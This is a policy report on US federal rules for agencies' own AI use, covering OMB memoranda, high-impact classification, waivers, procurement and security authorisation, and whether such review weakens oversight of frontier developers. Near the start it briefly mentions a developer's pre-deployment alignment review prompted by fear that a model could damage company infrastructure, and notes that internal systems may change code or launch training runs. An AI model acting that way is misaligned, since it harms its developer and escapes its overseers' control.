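# Review Requirements on Government AI Use and the State's Capacity to Oversee Frontier Developers

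## What is the argument, and what do its terms mean?

Review requirements are duties that governments often place on their own agencies to assess an AI system, consult people about it, document it, or get approval for it, before or during its use. In the United States, the main AI-specific duties come from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which issues memoranda telling federal agencies how to manage AI. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, face few such duties when their own staff use those models. Critics argue that this difference slows government down, keeps officials from learning how AI works, and eventually leaves the state unable to oversee the developers. Others, especially civil rights and privacy groups, think a government with power over people's income and liberty should check its AI tools before using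 them.

On 24 February 2026, staff at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began using an early version of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. In the system card, a developer's published account of a model's tests and risks, Anthropic explained that it had first held a 24-hour internal review of the model's alignment, roughly whether it behaves as its makers intend, because it feared damage to the company's infrastructure. Anthropic had never before held such a review ahead of wide internal use. The public learned of the model about six weeks after staff began using it.

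Suppose a federal agency that pays disability benefits wants a model already on general sale to recommend which claims to grant. In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, OMB director Russell Vought (2025) told agencies to presume that such a use is "high-impact", OMB's label for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. Before using the model on any claim, the agency must test it, write an assessment of its likely effects, have someone who took no part in the development review that assessment, and get an official to sign for the risk. It also needs a separate security authorisation. According to Air Force Times, the Department of Veterans Affairs says that every high-impact system must have an impact assessment and a risk mitigation plan before it is used.

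The contrast is real but a little unfair. Engineers who write code with a model are not deciding anyone's pension, and an agency whose staff used the same model to write code would usually escape the high-impact rules too. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) cites a federal inventory of 3,611 AI uses, of which 445, about one in eight, are high-impact. But a developer's internal use is not always low-stakes. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that staff may work with versions that comply with any request, and that an internal system may be able to change experimental code or launch training runs. The gap therefore comes partly from the kind of use, and only the part that comes from who the user is shows a double standard.

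### The four steps

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Government faces extra review.
2. Review slows its AI use.
3. Less use means less skill.
4. Less skill means weaker oversight of developers.

The argument's best-known proponents do not defend all four steps in one place. Pahlka (2024), in *AI meets the cascade of rigidity*, explicitly limits her discussion to AI inside government operations. The letter that Stanford RegLab (2023) sent to OMB is mostly about benefits systems. Caputo comes closer to the last step when he objects to dismantling expert agencies just as advanced AI requires more of them, but he is criticizing the Supreme Court there, not the review of AI. The full argument combines claims from different writers, and a reader can accept the first two steps without accepting the rest.

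Whether government faces extra review is mostly a question of law. A legal duty that binds an agency but not a private body doing the same thing with the same model would confirm that it does. The answer may depend on which private body a critic compares the agency with. An agency might face more review than a frontier developer using its own model, but about as much as, for example, an insurer using a bought model to decide claims. The claim would also be weaker if agencies mostly avoided their duties in practice, through waivers, exempt pilots or findings that a use is not high-impact, because duties that are not carried out do not slow agencies down.

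The claim that review slows adoption is about time, so the best evidence would be project records showing how many months went to review and how many to waiting for money, data, staff or a contract. Two comparisons could also help. OMB exempts small, short pilots from its safeguards for high-impact AI, and exempts the intelligence agencies altogether. If exempt projects start no sooner than similar ones under the rules, something other than review is slowing adoption. If uses just below the high-impact threshold go live much earlier than similar uses just above it, review is probably the cause. Both comparisons would be imperfect, because agencies decide for themselves whether a use is high-impact, and the intelligence agencies do not have to publish an inventory of the AI they use.

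The argument assumes that officials who use AI become better at judging it, but whether they do depends on the kind of use. A claims examiner who puts questions to a vendor's chatbot learns something about its mistakes but very little about how to test systematically what it can do. The assumption would be supported if officials in agencies that use AI heavily judged models better than officials elsewhere, and if the difference appeared only after the use began. It would be weakened if the skill stayed with contractors. Review itself may also teach officials to judge models, which would be a bigger problem for critics of the requirements. An agency that lacks access to a model's code must still test it before a high-impact use, for instance by querying the service and observing the output, which is an elementary form of what a professional evaluator does. If officials learn mainly from such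 work, removing the requirement would reduce their skill.

Whether less skill means weaker oversight depends on what currently limits oversight. Skill in the rest of government could help if overseers lack people who understand models, but it would help much less if they lack legal power or access. In the first case, one would expect overseers to recruit from agencies that use AI and to do better work as a result. Kwon and Casper argue that regulators cannot reliably determine for themselves which systems a company runs internally, what those systems can do or how staff use them. Using a released product every day does not let an official examine an unreleased one.

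The argument also needs all four steps to be true. Someone who gives each step an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the whole argument about a 41 per cent chance. The effect also shrinks along the chain, so it can be very small even if every step is true. Suppose, using invented figures, that review explains a fifth of the shortfall in government's AI use, that the shortfall in use explains a fifth of the shortfall in skill, and that the shortfall in skill explains a fifth of the weakness in oversight. If these effects multiply, review accounts for less than one per cent of the weakness in oversight.

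### The terms

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out what it decides to do, including the staff, skills, data and tools this takes. Pahlka's shorter definition, the ability of a government to achieve its policy goals, means the same thing. Capacity varies by task, so a state may be good at paying pensions and bad at testing AI models. The argument therefore needs a reason to think that what officials learn in one job carries over to another.

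An AI impact assessment is a written account, made before deployment, of a system's purpose, data, expected benefits and possible harms. OMB also requires the costs, a timetable for reassessment, the independent reviewer's comments and the signature of whoever accepts the risk. The agency must document the potential effects of using *or not using* AI, so the harm from not using it already counts, at least on paper. Both critics and defenders tend to overlook this requirement.

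A consultation mandate is a duty to seek the views of the public, or of the people a system affects. Vought's suggestions to agencies range from watching people try the system, to collecting comments through a form, to holding public hearings. An agency can put up a comment form in an afternoon, but formal rulemaking with public comment can take years, as the RegLab letter warns, so knowing that a rule "requires consultation" is almost no help in predicting how much delay it will cause.

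Procurement is the government's purchase of goods and services, normally by contract. Its rules apply in addition to any review of the AI, so a project stalled in procurement can easily be mistaken for one stalled in review.

OMB writes the rules, supplies templates, collects each agency's yearly inventory of AI uses and chairs a council of the agencies' chief AI officers. It does not approve individual systems. An official inside the agency accepts the risk. The agency's chief AI officer may grant a waiver, which is a written decision excusing a use from one or more of the required safeguards, and must report it to OMB. When approval is slow, the delay usually arises within the agency, though it may well come from fear of what OMB, Congress or a court will say later.

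The Social Security Administration's page *Super intelligence at Social Security* may confuse readers because it now uses "super intelligence" throughout to mean AI of any kind. The agency reports there that it has used AI for more than 20 years. The plans on the page still follow the 2025 memorandum.

### User, buyer, overseer

The phrase "government and AI" covers three roles that call for different skills. As a user, government uses AI models for its own tasks, and its staff need to know when the output is wrong. As a buyer, it needs people who can write contracts that keep its data under its control, avoid dependence on one vendor, and let someone check the vendor's claims. As an overseer, it regulates AI developers and tests their models. This requires legal authority, access to systems that are not on sale, and specialists who can look for dangerous capabilities.

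The scope clause of Vought's memorandum separates these roles sharply. The memorandum covers AI that agencies develop, use or acquire. It excludes the rules agencies write for other people's AI, the assessment of a product because its provider is a target of enforcement, and the development of testing methods and standards for general use. A footnote gives the example of an agency that examines an AI tool to find out whether the tool breaks the law, which the memorandum doesn't cover, though it does cover the agency's use of the same tool to investigate somebody else.

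This matters for the fourth step. CAISSI, formerly the AI Safety Institute and then CAISI, is the Commerce Department centre that tests frontier models. OMB's requirements do not directly burden its work on general methods for testing those models, though they may burden its own office use of AI. If the requirements weaken oversight, they must do so indirectly, by depriving the overseers of people and know-how they would otherwise have drawn from the rest of government. A critic who shows that a benefits office waited a year for a claims tool has shown something about government as a user of AI, but still has to make most of the case that the requirements weaken oversight.

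The roles can also conflict. The Department of Defense designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and in the dispute that followed, a federal court in California granted the company a preliminary injunction. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* describes the dispute as centering on questions about autonomous weapons and contract terms permitting "any lawful use". The government was involved as a customer, but the designation could hurt a developer in much the same way as a regulator's penalty.

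### Who disagrees, and about what

Administrative law scholars and government technology reformers make most of the case against the requirements. Nicholas Bagley's *The Procedure Fetish* makes the general argument, challenging his field's faith in procedure. Pahlka, who helped found the US Digital Service, applies a similar worry to software and AI. These critics are a fairly small group, and Pahlka also signed the RegLab letter, so agreement between her own writing and the letter is weaker evidence than it looks.

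Civil rights, privacy and labour organisations defend the review requirements. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Comments on OMB 2023 0020 Draft Guidance for Agency Use of AI* (2023) called impact assessments and consultation with affected groups essential. The Brennan Center asked OMB to end its blanket exemptions for intelligence agencies and national security systems, and the ACLU's *Comments on OMB Memo* (2023) also sought stronger safeguards. Public Knowledge's *Big Tent Letter on OMB Comments* (2023), which the Service Employees International Union joined, went furthest, saying agencies should use only AI that is "proven to be equitable". These groups and RegLab were all responding to a draft from late 2023. OMB has since replaced the memorandum based on that draft, so the duties they disputed may no longer be in force.

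The two camps are closer than their titles suggest. Pahlka writes that "we need constraints on the use of AI", and the RegLab letter supports testing in real conditions. They disagree about which requirements do enough good to justify their burden. The burden alone cannot settle that, because both delays and faulty systems harm people. As an example of delay, according to the RegLab letter, states paid 97 per cent of unemployment claims on time before the pandemic, but the rate fell below 60 per cent once applications surged.

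Suppose an agency decides 100,000 claims a year, and a new model would bring each decision forward by a month. A three-month review of the model then makes 25,000 people wait an extra month. Suppose also that a faulty model would wrongly refuse 1,000 people in the year before anybody noticed, and that the review would certainly catch the fault. If the chance of a fault is one in two, the agency can expect the review to prevent 500 wrongful refusals, which many people would think worth the wait. If the chance is one in a hundred, the agency can expect it to prevent ten, with the same delay.

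## What must a federal agency do before it uses AI?

How long a review takes depends first on what the rules require. Congress has never listed the steps a federal agency must take before it uses AI. It told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to write them, and OMB has done so twice. It issued memorandum M-24-10 in March 2024, under President Biden, and replaced it in April 2025, under President Trump, with M-25-21, a memorandum by OMB Director Russell Vought.

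### Where the rules come from

In the last weeks of his first term, President Trump signed Executive Order 13960, which set nine principles for government use of AI and told agencies to keep an inventory of the AI they use. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue guidance after taking public input. OMB had still not done so in 2022, when Congress repeated the instruction in the Advancing American AI Act and told OMB to draw on the order's principles. The next step was President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which called for minimum practices wherever government AI affects people's rights or safety (Friedler and Selbst, *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, 2025). OMB published draft guidance two days later, so it had clearly started work before the order. It issued the final memorandum, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency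 Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), as M-24-10.

Trump revoked Biden's order when he returned to office, and on 23 January 2025 he gave OMB sixty days to revise the memorandum. Vought issued M-25-21 on 3 April, ten days late. It is about a third shorter than M-24-10, but Friedler and Selbst found much more continuity than they had expected. Friedler contributed to M-24-10 while working in the Biden White House, so she has some reason to see its influence in the new memorandum, but the texts mostly support their finding. Both memoranda use the same definition of AI and the same test for waivers, and both require agencies to stop using AI that fails the requirements.

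A president can withdraw most of these duties without asking Congress. By statute, OMB must have some form of guidance, each agency must publish a compliance plan every two years until 2036, and agencies must keep the inventory. OMB itself created the high-impact category, its safeguards, the waiver test and the duty to stop, and a new director could rewrite them. A president could also revoke Executive Order 13960, although the 2022 Act still directs OMB to its principles. Friedler and Selbst suggest that the statutes limited the 2025 revision in two ways. The AI in Government Act mentions civil rights, so OMB could not drop the subject completely, and the Act's requirement for public input gave officials a reason not to start over.

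M-25-21 is still the governing text, though later measures have made minor additions. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04, 2025) covers contracts for language models. A separate directive ordered national security agencies to move faster on AI (DiMolfetta, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, 2026). An order of 29 September 2026 replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in agencies' vocabulary, but according to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, it left existing legal definitions unchanged for now.

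### What counts as high-impact

The heaviest duties apply only to high-impact AI. Vought defines this as AI whose output is "a principal basis for decisions or actions", where the effect is "legal, material, binding, or significant" and falls on at least one of the following:

1. the civil rights, civil liberties or privacy of a person or organisation;
2. their access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes;
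3. their access to critical resources or services that government provides;
4. people's health and safety;
5. public safety or critical infrastructure;
6. strategic assets or resources, including high-value property and information that the government has marked as sensitive or classified.

The 2025 memo also lists fifteen kinds of use that agencies should presume to be high-impact: safety-critical functions of infrastructure and emergency services; the movement of robots, vehicles and industrial machinery; attack and active defence; hazardous chemicals and biological agents; the design and testing of equipment whose failure would endanger people; diagnosis, treatment and the allocation of care under public insurance; entry to government buildings; sanctions and export controls; limits on protected speech; police work such as identifying suspects and forecasting crime; risk assessments of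 foreigners who want to enter or stay; biometric searches for people in public places; benefits and other critical services; the terms of federal employment; and translation that is legally binding or directly informs a decision. The list is shorter than the one in M-24-10, leaving out election systems and most uses in education. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* points out that it also omits copying a person's likeness without consent.

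The presumption is weaker than the list suggests. In M-24-10, OMB applied it to any AI that would "control or significantly influence" a listed outcome. An agency could avoid the presumption only if its chief AI officer personally decided, after a written risk assessment, that the use did not meet the definition, and told OMB within 30 days. In M-25-21, the presumption covers only AI that is already a principal basis for a decision, and agencies are likely to dispute whether it is. Any "appropriate agency official" can now make the finding and notify the chief AI officer in writing. The body of the memorandum says agencies must give OMB these findings on request, while the table of actions at the end says they must report them to OMB directly.

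Neither memorandum defines "principal basis". OPM, the government's personnel office, interpreted the term for recruitment in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (August 2026). According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), OPM thinks an output generally isn't a principal basis if an official independently reviews the data behind it, checks the reasoning and then adopts the work. OPM's chief information officer wrote that agencies were too often treating any use of AI in hiring as high-impact. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology welcomed the clear instructions but objected that a tool can assess candidates, recommend some of them and strongly influence who gets the job without being subject to the safeguards.

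Both of them can cite M-25-21. One footnote accepts that AI can be part of a benefits or hiring process without being high-impact, and the main text adds that a use may be high-impact whether or not a human oversees it. OPM's test seems sensible where the official's review really is independent, but an agency that wants to avoid the safeguards has an incentive to assume that independence.

Some of this trouble comes from having a single threshold. Friedler and Selbst describe a Canadian alternative, a questionnaire that turns answers about the stakes, the risks and the planned safeguards into a score. A higher score brings more duties, and at the highest level the Treasury Board, Canada's counterpart to OMB, must approve the system. A Canadian department still answers the questions about its own project, but a slightly generous answer is less likely to exempt the project from every safeguard.

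### The seven minimum practices

Vought requires seven minimum practices for high-impact AI. He mostly addresses them to "agencies" and leaves each agency to decide who does the work.

1. Testing comes before launch. The agency tests the system against the results it expects in real use and writes a plan for reducing the risks. An agency without access to the vendor's model need not query it directly. It may send the vendor test data and get the results back instead, which relies rather heavily on the vendor's honesty.
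2. The AI impact assessment must also be complete before launch. Besides the contents described earlier, it compares the expected benefit with the agency's existing process and judges whether the data suit the purpose. The independent reviewer works for the same agency. The official who accepts the risk must receive the reviewer's comments, but M-25-21 gives the reviewer no power to block the project.
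3. Monitoring begins after launch. Staff test the system and review it periodically, "where feasible", looking for security problems, poorer performance, possible breaches of privacy or civil rights law, and changes in the data or the way people use it. They must keep the system's documentation in order. M-24-10 required a human review at least once a year, whereas M-25-21 sets no interval.
4. Training is for the people who operate the system, and it continues periodically. It must deal with the particular system and its use. M-24-10 named automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion too readily, as something to train against, and M-25-21 does not. No particular document results.
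5. Human oversight lasts as long as the system is in use. The agency decides who intervenes and who answers for the results, and provides a fail-safe where practicable. A person need not approve every output: a safety mechanism that has to act instantly is OMB's own example. Again, M-25-21 prescribes no separate document.
6. Appeals follow a decision. People whom an AI-enabled decision harms must have timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". An agency that already hears appeals may extend that process, so the record is normally the appeal file.
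7. Feedback runs through design, development and use. The agency must give users and the public a way to comment, where appropriate, and take the comments into account. It need not publish a reply.

Agencies must document that they have carried out all seven duties and show OMB when it asks, but only the impact assessment has prescribed contents. An agency could therefore meet several of the duties with very little paperwork. Phrases such as "where feasible" allow a light process for an agency that wants one, but a cautious agency's lawyers can't tell from them when they have done enough. M-25-21 also sets no limit on how long any of the steps may take.

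### Exclusions, pilots and waivers

M-25-21 doesn't cover some uses, including AI that is part of a national security system and most research, basic or applied. Software that only follows rules written by people doesn't count as AI under the memo. Simple statistical methods can count, because Vought keeps OMB's instruction that no system is too simple to qualify. Friedler and Selbst give the example of a Department of Veterans Affairs tool that estimates patients' risks with logistic regression, a standard formula for calculating a probability.

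A pilot is exempt from the seven practices if it is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies it. The agency must track the certification centrally, apply the practices where practicable and, when possible, let people choose whether to take part. M-25-21 doesn't define "limited". A pilot with 500 claimants over three months would surely qualify, but an agency might try to argue that one with 20,000 claimants over a year does too. M-24-10 had no exemption for pilots and treated them as a last stage of testing, with safeguards already in place. It did excuse AI that an agency used solely to evaluate a product before buying it or to run the required tests in controlled conditions.

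For a full deployment, the chief AI officer may waive one or more practices for a specific system if the officer finds that following them would either increase the overall risk to safety or rights or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer cannot delegate the decision and must base it on a written risk assessment, report it to OMB within 30 days and certify every year that the waiver is still valid. The agency publishes a summary of its waivers and the reasons for them, as far as law and government policy allow, or states that it has none. OMB had already required public disclosure of waivers in M-24-10, although Brookings treats it as new in 2025.

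The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the new policy calls chief AI officers "change agents and AI advocates". An official with that job may not be the best judge of whether a safeguard gets in the way. This conflict predates the new policy, since M-24-10 also made the same officer responsible for both promoting AI and controlling its risks.

A Department of Homeland Security directive that took effect in September 2026 gives the department's chief AI officer wider powers to waive anything in it, even its list of prohibited uses, according to FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026). Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology complained that such a waiver needs no independent review or public notice and never expires. The directive does require waivers to be consistent with government-wide policy, so on paper OMB's two grounds still govern the seven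 practices. The waiver power therefore matters most for the department's own rules that have no equivalent in M-25-21, such as its ban on improper large-scale surveillance.

An agency with no exemption or waiver must safely stop using a high-impact system that does not comply. Under M-24-10, that duty took effect on 1 December 2024, with extensions of up to a year. M-25-21 set a new deadline, giving agencies 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document their compliance. It also dropped OMB's 2024 instruction not to use AI whose benefits did not meaningfully outweigh its risks. The assessment required by M-25-21 must still describe both, and an agency must still stop using a system if it cannot reduce the risks properly, but it no longer has to find that the benefits are greater.

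### What changed in 2025

| | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk categories | Two, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting", with extra duties for the former | One, "high-impact", with a single set of duties |
| Consultation with affected groups | Agencies must consult affected communities about AI that affects rights | Agencies must give users and the public a way to comment, where appropriate |
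| Opt-out | A human alternative where practicable, with exceptions such as fraud detection | None, except "when possible" in a pilot |
| Bias testing | Agencies must test for significant differences in performance between demographic groups and reduce harmful ones | No separate test; assessment and monitoring must consider civil rights |
| Notice | Agencies must tell people when AI leads to an adverse decision about them | No individual notice, except as part of the choice offered in a pilot |
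| Waivers | Two grounds, a report to OMB and a public summary | The same |
| Pilots | No general exemption | Exempt on conditions |

The columns differ most in what an individual can expect. The civil rights groups that asked OMB for consultation in 2023 got it in M-24-10 and lost most of it about a year later. Oddly, under the rules in the opt-out and notice rows, a person whose claim goes through a small pilot may get a warning and a choice, but neither is required once the system is finished.

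Friedler and Selbst argue that the shorter wording on bias also weakens the policy. M-24-10 told agencies to reduce harmful disparities even if they were lawful. M-25-21 refers only to unlawful discrimination and drops the words "equity" and "bias". The Trump administration also rejects the theory of disparate impact, under which a practice can be unlawful because it harms one group more than another, regardless of intent. Few people design a benefits model to discriminate, so this is the theory most likely to reveal a fault in one. An agency may still compare error rates between groups, and a careful one would, but OMB no longer specifically tells it to.

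### Who can enforce the duties?

Both memoranda contain a footnote stating that they govern only agencies' own use of AI. Vought writes that M-25-21 "does not create rights or obligations for the public", so a claimant who discovers that an agency skipped its impact assessment would probably lose in court if they relied on M-25-21 alone. The claimant could still challenge the refusal under the law that governs the benefit, or argue that the agency broke a privacy or discrimination statute, and the missing assessment might then be useful evidence. In the footnote, OMB also asks that the rest of the memorandum stay in effect if a court suspends part of it, so it thought litigation was possible.

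Enforcement otherwise stays inside the executive branch. The chief AI officer oversees compliance, and OMB can carry out accountability reviews or ask for documents. Outsiders have only the public inventory and the summaries of findings and waivers, which they can use to embarrass an agency but not to make it test a model.

### An example: disability appeals

Suppose an agency has 10,000 disability appeals waiting, hears 1,000 a month, and wants a language model to sort the files and summarise each one. Deciding requests for critical federal benefits is on Vought's list, so the project is presumed high-impact. The agency's duties then depend on how officials use the output.

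The agency might use the model only to order the queue. If it wants the oldest appeals heard first, a fixed rule will do, and the memorandum doesn't apply because the process uses no AI. If the model reads the files and moves the most urgent or the strongest cases forward, its output is the main and perhaps only basis for the order. A claimant whom the model moves from the first month's hearings to the last waits nine months longer, which looks like a significant effect on access to a benefit, although the agency could reasonably say that a place in the queue doesn't decide anyone's entitlement. If the agency finds that the use is not high-impact, the seven practices don't apply, but an official records the finding and notifies the chief AI officer, and the agency publishes a summary and lists the use in its inventory. Otherwise, all seven apply. Vought wants them to be proportionate to the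 risk, so testing might concentrate on whether the model repeatedly delays one kind of case, such as mental illness claims with long and untidy records.

The summaries are harder to classify. A summary is a principal basis for the decision if the official reads nothing else, but not if the official reads the whole file and uses the summary to find things in it. An official who reads only the summary may never know that a specialist's report existed if the model leaves it out.

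If the model drafts a decision for an official to sign, M-24-10 would almost certainly have presumed that it affected rights, because a draft significantly influences the outcome. The chief AI officer would have had to rebut that presumption personally. Under M-25-21, the agency could borrow OPM's reasoning about hiring and argue that the official's independent review takes the draft outside the high-impact category. Whether the review is independent depends on the workload. An official who must sign twelve drafts in an eight-hour day has forty minutes for each. That is enough time to compare the draft with the model's summary, but rarely enough to check either against several hundred pages of medical evidence. If the official can't make that check, the draft is a principal basis for the decision, even if the procedure manual requires independent review, and the agency must follow all seven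 practices.

If the model itself decides benefit claims, M-25-21's requirements clearly apply. Before launch, the agency must test the model, perhaps on past appeals with known outcomes, and write a mitigation plan and an impact assessment. It must also get comments from an independent reviewer, have an official sign to accept the risk, train its staff, and decide who can intervene or switch the system off. After launch, it must monitor the results, take feedback, and let refused claimants appeal to a human reviewer. M-25-21 doesn't forbid fully automated decisions, although the law governing the benefit might. M-24-10 would also have required the agency to consult disabled people, compare error rates between groups, tell refused claimants that AI had led to the decision and, where practicable, let them choose a human instead.

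The agency could postpone most of this work by starting with a certified pilot. A waiver would be harder to justify, because the chief AI officer would have to explain why a particular practice, such as testing, was an unacceptable impediment to critical operations. The backlog alone would not be enough, since officials could go on deciding appeals as they do now.

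## Which buying, security and paperwork rules apply as well?

To use a model, the agency with 10,000 disability appeals must complete OMB's minimum practices and also buy the service, accept the security risk, assess the effect on claimants' privacy and decide which of the model's inputs and outputs to keep. Most of these additional duties are older than language models and would also apply to an online calendar.

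### From contract to records

Acquisition usually comes first. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the common rulebook for federal contracts, officials define what they need, research the market, invite offers, evaluate them and sign a contract. More expensive purchases require more work. Since October 2025, officials have generally been able to spend up to $15,000 without seeking competing quotes. On a large contract, a losing bidder may protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, which has up to 100 days to decide. A timely protest usually freezes the contract during that time. The government began formal rulemaking in 2026 to streamline the regulation, with proposals on competition, planning and protests, according to Law360's *FAR Council Takes Aim At Acquisitions, Contract Terminations*.

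A commercial model normally runs on servers the agency doesn't own, so FedRAMP, the programme that authorises cloud services for use across federal agencies, applies. The vendor documents how it meets the required security controls (more than 300 at the moderate level), an independent assessor tests them, and the vendor keeps reporting weaknesses afterwards. The traditional route also requires an agency to sponsor the vendor. *Cloud Security*, a January 2024 GAO report, gives cost estimates ranging from tens of thousands of dollars to millions. Agencies can avoid much of the wait by using a model through a big cloud platform that is already authorised, though the version there may be older than the one on general sale.

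The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, runs FedRAMP and began rebuilding it as FedRAMP 20x in March 2025. Vendors on the new route replace much of the written description of their security with automated evidence, and they need no sponsor. GSA later gave priority to AI assistants for federal staff's everyday use. In the summer of 2025, GSA reported that the wait for an authorisation had fallen from over a year to about five weeks. That figure covers the queue for GSA's own review and excludes the months vendors take to prepare. Most of the gain came from clearing the backlog on the old route while 20x was still a small pilot.

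Federal law makes each agency responsible for the security of its own systems, so before an agency uses a FedRAMP-authorised service, one of its officials must grant an authority to operate. This is a formal acceptance of the security risk of running the system. Staff first rate the harm that a leak, corrupted data or an outage would do, then choose controls, check that they work, and send the results to the official. They can reuse the FedRAMP evidence for the vendor's side, but they must examine the agency's side themselves, including who can log in and which databases the model can read.

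In 2018, GSA's in-house software team, 18F, said it had cut this process from about six months to 30 days for its own projects. The underlying law did not change, so most of the six months must have come from how the organisation handled the work. However, 18F was unusually skilled, and GSA closed it in 2025.

The E-Government Act of 2002 requires a privacy impact assessment before an agency develops or buys technology that handles identifiable information about the public. Staff record what information the system collects, why, who will receive it and how the agency will protect it. A senior official reviews the document, and the agency normally publishes it. If an existing assessment covers the appeal files, an update may be enough. If the model puts those files to a new use, the Privacy Act may also require a public notice and a 30-day comment period. The law sets no time limit for the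 assessment itself, so an agency could finish one in a week or leave it in a queue for months.

Records rules apply once staff start using the model. In August 2026 the National Archives told agencies that using AI does not by itself create a federal record (Will, 2026, *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*). Staff should keep AI material if they rely on it in a decision, use it for official business, circulate it or put it into an agency system. They do not have to keep unused query results or private meeting notes. Agencies must keep models and code they wrote or commissioned, but they do not have to keep commercial software that they have not significantly modified.

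For the disability agency, a summary that an official relied on is therefore a record, and the prompt that produced it probably is too, but the model is not. If the vendor retires the model before a claimant's appeal is heard, nobody can rerun the file to find out whether the model regularly leaves out specialists' reports. The agency would need its own earlier test results, which is one reason to do the testing that OMB requires and keep the results.

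These layers need not run one after another, and overlapping them can greatly shorten a project. Suppose, with invented figures, that the contract takes four months, the authority to operate six, the privacy assessment two and the AI impact assessment three. If one small team does them in turn, the project takes fifteen months, and abolishing the AI assessment would save three. If separate teams do the last three at the same time once the contract is signed, the project takes ten months, and abolishing the AI assessment would save nothing, because the authority to operate would still take six months. A critic who claims that AI review delays a project therefore has to show that the review finishes last or takes staff away from whatever does.

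The reviews also repeat a good deal of paperwork. The security official checks whether an attacker could get at the files, and the privacy official checks whether the agency should be using them this way. Neither checks whether the summaries are accurate. But both need a description of the system, its data, its users and its vendor, and so does the author of the AI impact assessment. An agency could write that description once and reuse it, and many complaints about duplicated forms are about agencies not doing so.

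### GSA's shared deals

GSA has also tried to shorten the buying stage through its OneGov programme, in which it negotiates one price for the whole government and agencies order at that price. Agencies paid almost nothing under the early AI deals. OpenAI charged each agency $1 for ChatGPT, far below the amount at which an official must start comparing quotes. According to Will (2026), in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*, OpenAI has since replaced that offer with discounted, usage-based prices that run to the end of 2028. Anthropic extended its offer of $1 a user to 31 October 2026.

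GSA credits OneGov's AI tools with savings of $1.4 billion across about 3.5 million federal employees, or $400 each. That figure presumably compares the deal with list prices, which many agencies would never have paid, so it is a poor measure of how much money the government saved. It is more plausible that OneGov made buying faster. But the bill now rises with use, so an agency that wants ChatGPT for all its staff must again find a budget for it, and that may become the main source of delay.

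USAi, a GSA platform that opened in August 2025, lets agencies try models from several developers in one place, so officials can practice comparing them before committing to a contract. It was also free at first, but by September 2026 Will was reporting that it no longer was. Neither OneGov nor USAi transfers the agency's own decisions to GSA. The disability agency would still need someone to accept the security risk of connecting a model to its case files.

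### Asking ten people the same question

Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency needs OMB's clearance before it asks ten or more people outside the federal government the same questions within twelve months, even if answering is voluntary. Congress wanted to keep agencies from overloading citizens and businesses with forms, and the Act covers surveys of software users as well as tax returns.

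The agency drafts the questions, estimates how long people will need to answer them, and publishes a notice with 60 days for comment. It then publishes a second notice, with 30 days for comment, and sends the package to OMB, which has 60 days to decide. These formal periods add up to between 90 and 120 days. According to the government's guide to the Paperwork Reduction Act, the whole process usually takes six to nine months, including drafting and internal approval, and many AI developers replace their top model sooner than that.

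Suppose the disability agency wants claimants to try letters drafted by a model and then answer the same six questions about whether they understood them. It can start tomorrow if it tests the letters on nine claimants, but testing them on forty requires clearance, which may take half a year. If one claimant in fifty would misread a letter badly enough to miss a deadline, the smaller test has about a 17 per cent chance of including at least one such claimant, and the larger test has about a 55 per cent chance.

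OMB's AI policy thus conflicts with its paperwork rules, but less than this example suggests. The regulations exempt direct observation, open invitations to comment and public meetings, which are close to the methods Vought recommends for getting feedback on high-impact AI. Staff may watch forty claimants read the letters and may talk freely with each of them. The rules don't normally cover questions to federal employees about their own work, so a tool for officials is easier to test than one for the public. OMB can also grant a generic clearance, which approves a type of study in advance so that each study needs only a quick check.

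An agency needs clearance to collect answers it can count, such as ratings on a standard form or responses to a question about disability or ethnicity that would let staff compare error rates between groups. An official who doesn't know the exemptions, or whose lawyers would rather not rely on them, may decide that user testing isn't worth the effort. One review requirement would then have weakened another, without helping claimants or staff.

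### Purchasing rules written for AI

On top of the general rules, OMB has issued three memoranda on buying AI. In M-24-18, from September 2024, OMB told agencies to involve privacy, security and civil rights staff in AI purchases, to write risk management into contracts and to avoid dependence on one vendor. In April 2025, less than two weeks after M-24-18 began to apply to new solicitations, OMB replaced it with M-25-22, the companion to Vought's memorandum on AI use. M-25-22 keeps much of the substance of M-24-18. It requires contracts to protect the agency's data, stop vendors from training commercial models on non-public data without consent, and let the agency move to a competitor. OMB also tells agencies in M-25-22 to favour AI made in the United States.

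M-26-04, from December 2025, carries out an executive order against "woke AI". Agencies may buy a language model only if it follows two "unbiased AI principles": truth-seeking, which includes admitting uncertainty, and ideological neutrality. They must get enough documentation from vendors to judge whether the model complies, such as the developer's acceptable use policy and its description of the model. The administration had already dropped OMB's separate test for demographic bias, so it has removed one review and added another, which applies to language models whether or not the use is high-impact.

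GSA then tried to put such duties into standard contract language. Its first draft, of 6 March 2026, covered data, intellectual property, and the origin and performance of models, and would have overridden vendors' terms. Crowell's *AI for Government* (2026) warned contractors that they had seven days left to comment. After strong objections, GSA published a narrower draft on 17 June and took comments until 3 August. It issued the final clause at the end of September as a deviation from its regulations, so contracting officers could use it before any formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on 19 October (Zava, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, 2026).

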